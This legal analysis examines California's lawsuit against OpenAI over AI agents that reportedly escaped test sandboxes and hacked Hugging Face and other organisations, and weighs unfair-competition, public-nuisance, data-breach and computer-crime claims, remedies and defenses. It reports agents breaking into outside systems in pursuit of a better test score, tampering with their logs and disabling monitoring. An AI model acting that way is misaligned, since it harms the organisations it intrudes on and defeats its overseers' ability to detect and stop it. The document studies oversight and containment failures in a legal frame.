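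According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to prevent a breakout. How much such statements could mislead people depends on how specific they are.

| Statement attributed to OpenAI | What a court would ask | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity" | Does this make any factual claim that evidence could disprove? | Low |
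| Its monitoring is robust | What did OpenAI say the monitoring consisted of? | Depends on the details |
| Its sandboxes are secure enough to prevent breakouts | Did OpenAI know of earlier breakouts or weaknesses? | High |
| Its tests are under strict control and constant oversight | Was anyone, or any working system, watching throughout? | High |

The first statement comes from an essay by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, quoted in the Los Angeles Times. The other three are the state's descriptions of what OpenAI said. A judge would need the original wording, because a claim that sandboxes are "designed to" prevent breakouts is much easier to defend than a claim that they do prevent them. The UCL does not require proof of bad faith to show that a practice is fraudulent, but a statement that was accurate when OpenAI made it would be difficult to call deceptive unless the company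 kept repeating it after it stopped being true.

The UCL generally allows four years to bring a claim, so it can cover safety statements that OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It also applies to statements about ordinary security, which SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might not cover.

OpenAI may argue that its customers did not care how it tested unreleased models. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", the California Supreme Court recognized that buyers can care about where and how a company makes a product even if the product works just as well. Security tests may matter more directly to AI customers. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in one incident, OpenAI's agents got into the system where the company stores its passwords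 and keys. A business that had given OpenAI confidential files would have good reason to want to know about it.

OpenAI has long warned about AI-powered cyberattacks, and those warnings could help either side. The company can argue that nobody who heard them would think its models were harmless. The state, which already cites the warnings to show that OpenAI understood the danger, can add that the company assured people it had the danger under control. A general warning does not correct a false statement about a particular safeguard, but the state's deception claim would be much weaker if OpenAI had said plainly that its agents sometimes escaped from tests.

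### The 2025 legal advisory

In early 2025, Bonta issued his two legal advisories on how existing law applies to AI, one for businesses generally and one for healthcare, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The general advisory, issued in January, discusses the UCL and laws on false advertising, competition, civil rights and data protection.

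It gives examples of claims about AI that could be deceptive, such as saying that a system has an ability it lacks, or claiming without a basis that it is accurate, is free from bias or meets industry standards. It also says that a business may be liable for supplying an AI product if it knows, or should know, that someone will use the product to break the law.

These examples mostly concern products that customers buy or use. A false claim that a company monitors its research models is similar to a false claim that its product meets a safety standard, so the advisory fits the deception part of the OpenAI case well. It gives much less guidance on how securely a developer must run an internal test. OpenAI can't claim it had no notice that the UCL applied to AI, but it can argue that the advisory did not specify what precautions to take.

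### What a court could order

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the state's suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. An injunction would need to be more specific, because a company cannot reliably obey an order to be "secure". It might require OpenAI to cut off internet access during certain tests, or to have a person respond to serious alerts within a set time. Intentionally violating a UCL injunction can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

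To get the injunction, the state has to show that the practices are continuing or likely to happen again, so the judge will need to know how well OpenAI's new safeguards work.

Restitution returns only money or property that a company obtained through the practice, and it goes to the people who had an interest in it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) says the state seeks to restore money that people and organizations "lost" because of OpenAI's practices, but restitution doesn't cover every such loss. A subscriber who paid for ChatGPT because of a misleading safety claim might get some money back. Hugging Face could not use restitution to recover what it spent investigating the attack, because OpenAI never received that money. It would need to sue for damages under another law.

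Disgorgement can take profits that did not come directly from the victims. In *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled that a private plaintiff could not get this remedy under the UCL. The legislature later made it available to the attorney general through AB 1366, which took effect in 2024. A false safety claim that helped sell subscriptions would be easier to connect to OpenAI's profits than an unsafe test of an unreleased model.

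Civil penalties do not depend on what OpenAI gained or what anyone lost. The court must impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation it finds. In setting the amount, it considers the seriousness, number, duration and willfulness of the violations, whether the company persisted in them, and the company's assets, debts and net worth. OpenAI told Myrow that it had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If the evidence confirms this, it would support smaller penalties for the other incidents.

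### Counting violations

The UCL does not define what counts as a single violation. Courts decide case by case, based on the type of practice, the number of victims and how often the company repeated its conduct. In older advertising cases, courts sometimes counted violations by the number of people who read or responded to an advertisement.

*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how quickly penalties can add up. The trial court found that the company had misled doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. It counted about 275,000 violations of the UCL and the false advertising law, based largely on how often the company circulated misleading material, such as instructions packed with its devices and marketing brochures. At $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, the penalties came to almost $344 million.

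The appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties but removed about $42 million for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had not proved what the representatives said. The attorney general had to prove what the company communicated, but not that each communication injured a patient.

The following illustrations apply the $2,500 maximum to two ways of counting violations in an AI case. Neither predicts what a court will do.

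| | What the court counts | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustration A** | 80 incidents, with two defendants liable for each | 80 × 2 × $2,500 | $400,000 |
| **Illustration B** | One million misled customers, with one defendant liable | 1,000,000 × 1 × $2,500 | $2.5 billion |

Illustration A assumes that every loss of control amounts to a UCL violation, which the state has yet to prove. It also assumes that both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC are liable for every violation. A court would want evidence of each organization's role in the testing or control over it.

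Illustration B would require evidence that the misleading statement reached a million customers. Sales figures alone would not prove this, because many people subscribe to ChatGPT without reading about how OpenAI tests its models. A notice that every customer had to view before signing up would be much better evidence than a technical report on OpenAI's website. If the court counted violations by web page instead of by reader, the maximum penalty against one defendant for 20 misleading pages would be only $50,000.

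A penalty in the billions would probably also face a constitutional challenge as an excessive fine. Under *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), California courts consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, penalties under similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. OpenAI's size would weaken an argument that it could not afford a large penalty, but the penalty would still have to bear some proportion to the conduct.

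### OpenAI's possible defenses

OpenAI could argue that internal research is not a business practice aimed at consumers. According to the Associated Press, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT. Those cases fit consumer protection law more naturally because the people affected used the product, whereas Hugging Face was not a customer in the test that led to the attack.

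The state will probably reply that OpenAI tests models as part of a business that sells access to them. The UCL does not limit "business act or practice" to sales, and the California Supreme Court has long read the phrase broadly. *Cel-Tech* involved harm to competitors. OpenAI's defense would be weak against the deception claim, because the company made its safety statements to the public. It is most persuasive against the claim that the testing was unfair, particularly if the judge adopts a test that requires injury to consumers.

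OpenAI could also describe its safety pledges as opinions or aspirations. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar Satellite Corp.* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's promises of "crystal clear" video and "CD-quality" sound as sales talk, but found its claims about the number of channels and the length of its on-screen program schedule specific enough to be potentially misleading. The state can likewise distinguish a commitment to humanity from a claim of constant oversight. A promise about the future can also be deceptive if the company does not intend to keep it. OpenAI's defense will probably defeat some of the broader claims, so the state should rely on statements that company records can prove or disprove.

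The state may have more difficulty with the location of the conduct. In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), employees from other states challenged a California company's failure to pay them overtime for work they did outside California. The California Supreme Court held that the UCL did not cover that work, even though the company had decided at its California headquarters to classify the employees as ineligible for overtime. OpenAI could similarly argue that a decision made in San Francisco to use a weak sandbox does not bring its agents' attacks under the UCL if the servers they attacked were elsewhere, such as those behind the Australian government websites.

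The state can answer that the unsafe test was the wrongful practice, wherever the victims were. If OpenAI designed, ran and supervised the test from San Francisco, much of that practice took place in California. For the deception claim, the state can rely on statements that OpenAI issued from California or that Californians read. Its case is weaker if it can prove only an unauthorized intrusion into a computer in another state or country. The court could also limit penalties to violations with a sufficient connection to California.

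Finally, OpenAI could ask the judge to leave technical standards to legislators. Under *Cel-Tech*, courts may not use the UCL to punish conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. OpenAI could note that SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not specify how secure a sandbox must be. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable care. An injunction with detailed testing rules might look like an attempt to impose through the courts what the state failed to enact.

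For similar reasons, courts have sometimes declined to decide UCL cases. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court let a judge decline to rule on a dispute about nursing home staffing because ruling on it would have required him to take over complicated work that belonged to a state health agency.

The state has two good replies. *Cel-Tech* distinguished between permitting conduct and merely failing to prohibit it, and nothing in SB 53 permits unsafe testing. Also, no California agency has the power to set or enforce testing standards for frontier models, so sending the dispute elsewhere would probably leave it unresolved. The state can further weaken OpenAI's objection by asking the judge to hold the company to safeguards it has already promised, because judges routinely interpret commitments and check evidence. The objection will be much stronger if the state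 asks for new technical rules that apply to every future model.

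## Can unsafe AI testing be a public nuisance?

In its second claim against OpenAI, California alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a wrong against a whole community, and asks a court to make the company end it. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI told its customers. California officials have used public nuisance law against street gangs and paint manufacturers.

### What the state has to prove

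Section 3479 of the Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, if it interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Unlawfully obstructing public waterways, parks or roads is also a nuisance. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a "considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. Section 3494, which the state's complaint cites, lets an authorized public body or officer abate a public nuisance, which means ending it or having a court order someone to end it.

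A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in some special way. This may be why the advocacy groups that sued OpenAI and its competitors in November relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) instead.

The leading case on what these sections require is *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). San Jose's city attorney sued 38 alleged gang members who dominated a four-block neighborhood, where they dealt drugs in the open and threatened residents. The California Supreme Court upheld an order that barred them from, among other things, appearing together in public there. It held that a judge could ban conduct that was not independently a crime, rejecting an appeals court's contrary view. The court wrote that what counts is the conduct's "inherent tendency to injure or interfere with" rights that the public shares.

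Under *Acuna* and later cases, the state must prove that:

- OpenAI's testing interfered with a right common to the public
- the interference was substantial, meaning that an ordinary person would find it seriously annoying or intolerable
- it was unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighed the social value of the conduct
- OpenAI caused the nuisance or helped to create it.

A public nuisance claim doesn't require proof that someone at OpenAI knowingly broke into a computer, which is a major advantage in a case about agents that acted without instructions.

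### How lead paint became a public nuisance

Public nuisance law originally dealt with things like blocked roads and foul-smelling workshops. Its best-known extension to products in California is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), in which ten cities and counties sued over lead paint inside homes. Children who swallow dust or flakes from the paint can suffer brain damage.

The appeals court rejected the companies' argument that paint on the walls of private houses could not interfere with a public right. It described housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and said the community had a collective interest in homes that do not poison children.

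Merely selling a dangerous product was not enough for liability, so the court looked for evidence that each company, or a predecessor, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while actually knowing that this use endangered children. It found such evidence against ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, including advertisements for interior lead paint.

The trial judge had ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting older homes and removing the hazard. The appeals court found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it limited the fund to homes built before 1951. The trial judge then reduced the amount to about $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million.

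### The opioid cases

Governments also tried this approach against companies that made or sold opioid painkillers, with mixed results. Three California counties and the city of Oakland sought up to $50 billion from four groups of manufacturers. After a trial in Orange County, Judge Peter Wilson ruled for the manufacturers in late 2021. He held that even if some of their marketing was misleading, the local governments had not shown that it caused medically inappropriate prescriptions. He said harm from appropriate prescriptions could not count as a public nuisance, because state and federal authorities had decided that patients should have access to these drugs.

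That ruling was mainly about missing proof, and as a trial court decision it does not bind other judges. Oklahoma's Supreme Court went further in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), reversing a $465 million judgment and holding that the state's nuisance law does not cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reasoned that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it and could face liability for decades, and that product sales rarely violate a right shared by the public.

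A federal judge applying California law reached a different result in San Francisco's case against Walgreens in 2022. He held Walgreens liable because its pharmacists had filled large numbers of suspicious opioid prescriptions without properly investigating the warning signs. Walgreens later settled for $230 million. The case resembles California's claim that OpenAI disregarded warning signs, although Walgreens also had specific legal duties to check prescriptions.

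In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General asked a court to abate what his complaint against OpenAI called "a dangerous public nuisance" and to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls the theory unusual and says it could set a precedent for regulating chatbots. The suit concerns ChatGPT after its release, so OpenAI can use many of the opioid manufacturers' arguments.

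Those arguments fit California's case less well. OpenAI had not sold the main model behind the Hugging Face attack to anyone. It chose the test, the computers and the safeguards, and it could have stopped the test if it had known what was happening. In those respects, the case is closer to older nuisance claims, in which someone kept a dangerous thing on their own premises and it hurt people outside.

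### Is there a public right to use the internet safely?

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, distinguishes a public right from rights that each person holds individually, such as the right not to suffer assault or fraud. In its example, a factory that pollutes a stream and deprives 100 landowners of the water has not necessarily created a public nuisance, but it has created one if the pollution kills the fish in a river where everyone has the right to fish.

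OpenAI can argue that a break-in is like the pollution that affects only the landowners. Each organization has a right to keep intruders off its own computers, but many such rights do not add up to a public right. If they did, nearly any crime with enough victims could be a public nuisance.

The state's best reply relies on *ConAgra*. Internet-connected systems now carry hospital records, payments and emergency calls, so their safe use is arguably as much a shared resource as housing. The California Attorney General's Office argues that if OpenAI loses control of its agents again, they could endanger anything that depends on computers or the internet. California's statute also helps the state, because section 3480 refers to a considerable number of people and does not use the phrase "public right".

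The state also makes a narrower argument that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of property by disrupting local organizations and services, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. This argument follows the wording of section 3479 and does not need a new right to a safe internet. But the state would have to identify the Californians affected and what they could not use. Some of the known targets are outside California, such as the University of New Mexico's digital library, which was the target of an attempted hack according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint.

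A court would probably be more willing to recognize a public right in particular services that a community depends on than in the internet as a whole. The state would then have a narrower claim that requires more evidence.

### Can one attack on one company harm the public?

An attack on one company, even a serious one, normally looks like a private wrong, and the company can sue for its own losses.

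Many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, so the July attack could have spread to their systems if the agents had tampered with those files. However, the published accounts report that the agents were trying to get a better test score, not that they planted anything for others to download. The state would need evidence that outsiders lost access to something or had to act to protect themselves.

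Some of the other incidents involved other organizations, but section 3480 requires a nuisance to affect people "at the same time". Eighty incidents at different times do not obviously meet that condition, particularly if many were minor. The state can answer that the nuisance is OpenAI's insecure way of testing, and that the individual incidents are evidence of it. On that view, the testing endangered everyone with a connected system at once, and the statute allows for only some of them suffering damage. This is probably the state's better argument, but it makes the claim depend heavily on risk.

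### Is a risk of future harm enough?

The state's most serious concerns are about harm that has not happened. The complaint mentions fears of rogue agents interfering with power grids, hospital systems, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions, according to an NPR report cited in Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Bonta said the "scope and frequency" of the risk will only increase without sufficient safeguards, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

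Nuisance law sometimes allows courts to act before anyone is injured. The *Restatement* lists storing explosives in the middle of a city among the traditional examples of a public nuisance, and a city can ask a court to order the explosives moved before they go off. *Acuna*'s reference to an inherent tendency to injure also supports acting before serious harm occurs.

But fear of a danger alone is not enough. In *San Diego Gas & Electric Co. v. Superior Court* (1996), homeowners brought a private nuisance claim over electromagnetic fields from nearby power lines. The California Supreme Court said the claim required a finding that reasonable people would substantially fear physical harm from the fields and would consider the intrusion serious enough to outweigh the usefulness of the lines. The court did not let the claim proceed because that finding would have conflicted with the state utilities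 regulator's conclusion that there was too little evidence of danger.

California's evidence against OpenAI is stronger than the homeowners' was, because the company's agents have already broken into outside systems and no regulator has declared the testing safe. Other developers' statements also help the state, because they suggest that the damage from an AI catastrophe could be too large for anyone to pay for afterward, which is a good reason to prevent it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint quotes a November filing with federal securities regulators in which Anthropic warned about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". The complaint says Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

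OpenAI can still argue that the July attack shows a risk of similar attacks, not of a failed power grid. A judge would want to know how far the agents could have gotten into a hospital's or utility's systems with the skills and access they used against Hugging Face. The state needs expert evidence on this, since a general warning from a rival company is weak evidence about OpenAI's test environment.

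### Was the testing unreasonable, and did OpenAI cause the harm?

California argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger to companies, government bodies and ordinary internet users, according to IBTimes UK. As with the UCL's balancing test, the general usefulness of security testing does not fully answer this argument, because OpenAI could have run a safer version of the same test. OpenAI would have a stronger defense if it showed that the extra precautions were impractical in July or would have spoiled the results.

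Other nuisance cases have failed for lack of causation. In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), a California appeals court ruled for gun manufacturers because local governments had not connected the companies' sales practices to criminals' acquisition of guns. The connection is much more direct here because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during its own test, and no independent criminal chose to misuse them. The company could blame the unknown software flaws that the agents exploited, but it was testing how well the agents could exploit such flaws.

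OpenAI's knowledge may be harder to prove. The California Attorney General's Office says the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. If staff understood the signs and ignored them, the case would resemble *ConAgra*, where the companies actually knew of the danger. If they missed the signs, the state would probably have to rely on negligence, which can also support a nuisance claim. The state could argue that *ConAgra*'s actual-knowledge requirement applies to companies that promote products, not to those that run dangerous activities themselves. That distinction is sensible, but an appeals court might not adopt it.

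### The best case on each side

California can argue that this is a traditional nuisance in a new setting. On this account, OpenAI kept something dangerous on its own computers, removed some of its protections, failed to monitor it properly and let it out, harming people who had no say in the matter. Bonta made a simple version of this argument when he announced the suit. Barmann reported him as saying that companies should not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy."

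OpenAI can reply that the state's theory has no clear limit. A company that runs unpatched servers also endangers others, because criminals can take over the servers and use them for attacks. If creating a risk to connected computers is enough, thousands of businesses could be public nuisances, and judges would be setting security standards for all of them. California lost on similar grounds after it sued six carmakers in 2006 over their vehicles' contribution to global warming. A federal judge dismissed its federal nuisance claim because deciding it would have required policy choices that belonged to elected officials.

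That objection is a good reason to keep any ruling narrow, but it does not fully answer the allegations against OpenAI. The owner of an old server has not trained it to find and exploit weaknesses and then run it with reduced safeguards. A court could limit the ruling to developers that test a system's ability to attack computers, have warnings that it can escape, and still contain it poorly. The state would then mainly have to prove that the danger reached the public and continues.

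### Have OpenAI's changes since July ended the nuisance?

A court abates a nuisance that still exists or is likely to return. The paint companies had stopped promoting lead paint for interiors decades before the judgment, but the paint was still on people's walls. As far as the public knows, OpenAI's July test left no comparable hazard behind, so the state must show that the company's current testing poses a continuing danger.

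OpenAI says it has reduced that danger. Besides making its test environments more isolated, it says it is "investing significantly more" in its ability to intervene quickly when models misbehave, the Los Angeles Times reported. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters.

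The state can point to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents could disable monitoring. It also says in its complaint, quoted by the Associated Press, that the risk of future harm "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency". That claim is a reasonable criticism of the investigation but a weak basis for abatement, because the state must prove that the danger continues. It will need discovery to find out whether it does.

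A few months without a reported breakout would not prove that the new safeguards work. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence, especially if they show how often agents have tried to escape since August, how quickly staff noticed, and whether anyone stopped the test.

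### Could compliance with SB 53 be a defense?

Section 3482 of the Civil Code says that nothing done "under the express authority of a statute" can be a nuisance. OpenAI could argue that testing that complies with SB 53 cannot be a nuisance, because SB 53 assumes developers will build and test frontier models and sets out how to manage the risks.

California courts interpret this protection narrowly. In *Varjabedian v. City of Madera* (1977), a family sued over the smell from a city sewage plant. The California Supreme Court held that general laws allowing the city to build and run the plant did not expressly authorize the smell. Two years later, in *Greater Westchester Homeowners Association v. City of Los Angeles*, the court applied the same approach to airport noise. Under this approach, the protection applies only if the legislature contemplated the very act that caused the injury.

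SB 53 does not authorize a developer to let its agents into other people's computers. It does not grant permission to test at all, because developers never needed permission. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they write those frameworks themselves. If a framework counted as statutory authority, a developer could give itself immunity for a dangerous test by describing the test in its framework.

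Complying with SB 53 might still help OpenAI show that its conduct was reasonable, but only a little, because the law sets no minimum standard for containing a model. The state also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own policies, so the company would first have to win that dispute.

### What could a court order?

Abatement deals with a continuing hazard and does not compensate victims for past losses. Barmann says the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. As in *ConAgra*, a judge could make the defendant, here OpenAI, pay to remove a remaining hazard. For instance, OpenAI might have to find and close any access its agents still have to outside systems. Most of an abatement order would probably concern future tests.

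| Measure | What an order could require | What the judge would check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A person with authority to stop a test responds to serious alerts within a set time | Response times, including in drills with planted misbehavior |
| Secured test environments | Machines used for hacking tests have no route to the internet | Results of outside experts' attempts to get out |
| Outside checks | An independent expert inspects the setup before high-risk tests | The expert's reports, and how OpenAI fixed any problems |

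A judge supervising such an order would need a clear definition of the tests it covers. The order could cover any test in which a frontier model with reduced safeguards tries to find or exploit security flaws. A term like "dangerous testing" would lead to constant disputes. The judge would also need records that the agents cannot alter, since the agents in July tried to tamper with their logs.

Few judges could assess a sandbox without help. California's Evidence Code lets a judge appoint an independent expert, and the federal antitrust case against Microsoft offers a useful example. A 2002 judgment created a committee of three software experts, who could examine Microsoft's source code and interview its employees at the company's expense. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two selected the third. An AI committee's job would be harder because it would have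 to predict how a new model might behave as well as inspect the software around it. It would also have to report some security flaws to the judge confidentially, so that attackers could not use them.

The order would need regular updates as models improve. California judges can modify an injunction when the facts change materially, and a fixed review date would keep OpenAI from having to maintain safeguards that no longer work.

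An appeal could delay enforcement of a court order. The California Supreme Court explained in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021) that an order requiring a party to take new steps is ordinarily on hold during an appeal, while an order that preserves the existing situation by forbidding conduct usually stays in force. The state might therefore ask the judge to forbid certain tests unless specified protections are in place, though an appeals court would consider the order's practical effect as well as its wording. If the order were on hold for a year or more, OpenAI could be testing very different models by then.

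## Which data-security and computer-intrusion laws apply?

California requires companies to protect the personal information they hold about residents, and it makes knowingly accessing someone else's computer without permission a crime. Neither law fits the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI did not hold the data its agents searched, and no published account suggests that anyone at the company decided to break in.

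### The duty to protect personal data

Under section 1798.81.5 of the Civil Code, a business that owns, licenses or maintains personal information about Californians must protect it with security that is reasonable for that kind of information. The section defines personal information narrowly, as either a login and its password or someone's name together with a sensitive item, such as a Social Security number, medical information, or a bank account number with its access code. It does not list the precautions a business must take. In 2016 Kamala Harris, then attorney general, said in a report that a business lacked reasonable security if it did not adopt the relevant measures in the Critical Security Controls, a widely used list. Courts need not follow her office's opinion.

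The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers a much wider range of information, extending to almost anything that someone could reasonably link to a person or household, including an ordinary chatbot conversation stored under a user's account. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above $26.625 million and to smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale, and it also requires them to maintain reasonable security. The attorney general can sue over a violation, or the California Privacy Protection Agency can impose a fine itself. Either way, the maximum is $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional or involved the data of someone the business knew was under 16. These amounts took effect in January 2025, and the agency will next adjust them for inflation in January 2027.

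Consumers can sue under the CCPA only if poor security led to the theft or exposure of their unencrypted data. The data must be one of the sensitive types in section 1798.81.5 or an email address with its password. Consumers can recover statutory damages of $107 to $799 per incident without proving a loss, or actual damages if they are higher. For a breach affecting 100,000 Californians, statutory damages would total between $10.7 million and $79.9 million. Before seeking statutory damages, consumers must give the business 30 days to cure the violation, but improving security after a breach does not count as a cure.

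Many leaks fall outside this right to sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a California resident's lawsuit against OpenAI and Mixpanel after hackers obtained users' names, email addresses, locations and user IDs. None of these items is on the CCPA's list for private suits. The complaint also relies on common-law duties and an implied contract with users, which do not depend on that list.

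The agency's rules on cybersecurity audits took effect on January 1, 2026. They require a yearly audit of businesses above the CCPA's revenue threshold that handled the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households in the previous year, or sensitive information about at least 50,000 consumers. Businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data also need one. A business with more than $100 million in revenue in 2026 must certify its first audit by April 1, 2028, while smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030. The auditor may be an employee who is independent of the cybersecurity staff. The agency receives a certification that the business completed the audit, but not the auditor's report.

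OpenAI would almost certainly have to comply, but these audits are about protecting personal information. An auditor might pay little attention to a test sandbox that contained none, even if agents could escape from it into other companies' systems.

### What enforcement has produced

In 2024 Blackbaud, which sells data-management software to charities and schools, agreed to pay California $6.75 million over a breach that exposed information about millions of people, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws*. An intruder had spent about three months in the company's systems in 2020. Blackbaud at first wrongly told customers that the intruder had not reached bank account details or Social Security numbers. The settlement also required the company to limit how long it kept backup files containing personal information, strengthen its password controls, divide its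 network into segments and monitor it for suspicious activity. Blackbaud had revenue of about $1.1 billion in 2023, so these changes probably mattered more than the payment.

In a larger case that is still pending, Bonta sued the genetic-testing company formerly known as 23andMe in 2026. Willkie's *California sues 23andMe for cybersecurity deficiencies linked to 2023 data breach* (2026) explains that an attacker got into about 14,000 customer accounts by credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other websites). The attacker then used a coding error to take data on nearly 7 million people, including 855,541 Californians. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* accuses the company of failing to maintain reasonable security and of playing down the breach.

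The state similarly accuses OpenAI of poor precautions and misleading assurances. But against 23andMe, the state can rely on a specific legal duty to protect customers' genetic data. No comparable statute requires a developer to protect other companies from its agents.

### Who must tell whom about a breach

A business that discovers a breach of personal information it owns or licenses must notify the affected California residents within 30 days. SB 446 set this deadline by amending section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), the business may take longer if law enforcement needs the delay, or if the business has to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. A business that must notify more than 500 residents must also send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying the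 residents. Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements* notes that the earlier law required the sample but set no deadline for it.

A business that stores data for someone else must tell the owner about a breach immediately. The owner then has 30 days to notify residents, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025).

Section 1798.82 would apply to three kinds of AI incident as follows.

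| Incident | Who must give notice | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer leaks its users' chats | The developer | Affected Californians, if the chats include the listed kinds of personal information; the attorney general, if more than 500 residents are due a notice |
| A developer's agent breaks into another company and takes personal data | The company that the agent broke into | The same people and office, or the data's owner if the company only stored it |
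| A thief copies model weights that contain no personal data | Nobody | Nobody |

**Leaked chats.** Section 1798.82 uses nearly the same narrow definition of personal information as the reasonable-security law. If a chatbot update showed a named user's conversations to strangers, the developer would not have to notify her about a conversation on recipes, but it probably would about one on her diabetes, because the definition covers medical information, which includes a person's physical condition. The developer might have to search millions of conversations to find out whom it must notify. It could also argue that the section does not require notice because a stranger who briefly saw a conversation did not "acquire" it. The CCPA's security duty would still apply to both conversations.

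If the developer was running the chatbot for a clinic that owned the conversations, it would have to tell the clinic immediately. The clinic would then have to notify patients under this law or the federal rules on health data.

**A break-in by an agent.** Section 1798.82 does not require an intruder to notify its victim, which is a serious gap if the victim has not noticed the break-in. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected the activity. If those two had any personal data to report on, their notification deadlines would have started only when they discovered the breach or someone told them about it. A developer that delays telling a victim therefore also delays notice to the people whose data its agents took.

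The company that was attacked could also face questions about its own security. The developer had no duty under section 1798.81.5 to protect data it had never held, but it would have that duty if the agents copied the records into its logs, because it would then be maintaining personal information. The foreign patients whose health records OpenAI's agents allegedly accessed would have to rely on other laws, since these sections protect California residents.

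The notice requirement may not apply when AI agents get into their own developer's systems, as the state says happened at OpenAI. A company must give notice only if an "unauthorized person" acquired the data, and the Civil Code treats a corporation as a person, but not software. If agents take data from another company, their developer can be the unauthorized person, but if they take customer records from the developer itself, there may be no such person. A court might read the section more broadly to protect the customers, but the developer could argue from the wording that it doesn't have to notify them.

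Trade-secret and computer-crime laws protect a developer whose model weights are stolen, and SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer's duties are less clear if the weights can reproduce personal details from the training data. Under the CCPA since 2025, personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it, so the developer might owe the people whose details the weights contain reasonable security for those weights. It would not necessarily have to notify them of a theft, because section 1798.82, which governs breach notices, has its own definition of personal information.

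### California and federal hacking laws

Section 502 of the Penal Code, California's main computer-crime law, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer, or cause it to be accessed, without permission. Other parts of the section cover taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", meaning code designed to damage a system or use its data without the owner's permission. Someone who causes unauthorized access for the first time and does no damage faces a fine of up to $1,000. If the victim has to spend more than $5,000 checking its systems, the maximum is three years in custody and a $10,000 fine.

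The owner of the computer can also sue for its losses and an injunction. The attorney general cannot bring that civil claim on Hugging Face's behalf. He can prosecute a violation of section 502 or use it as the basis for an "unlawful" claim under the UCL, which has a lower standard of proof than a criminal case.

Under section 502, someone in one jurisdiction who causes access to a computer in another "by any means" is treated as having personally accessed it in both. The state could cite this provision for access to the Australian government websites, but it might not satisfy the separate limits on applying the UCL outside California.

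The first test may come from a private lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29 over the attack. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST is suing under the UCL on the ground that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. It does not say that agents hacked its own systems. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission and requiring safer development. OpenAI calls the suit "completely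 without merit".

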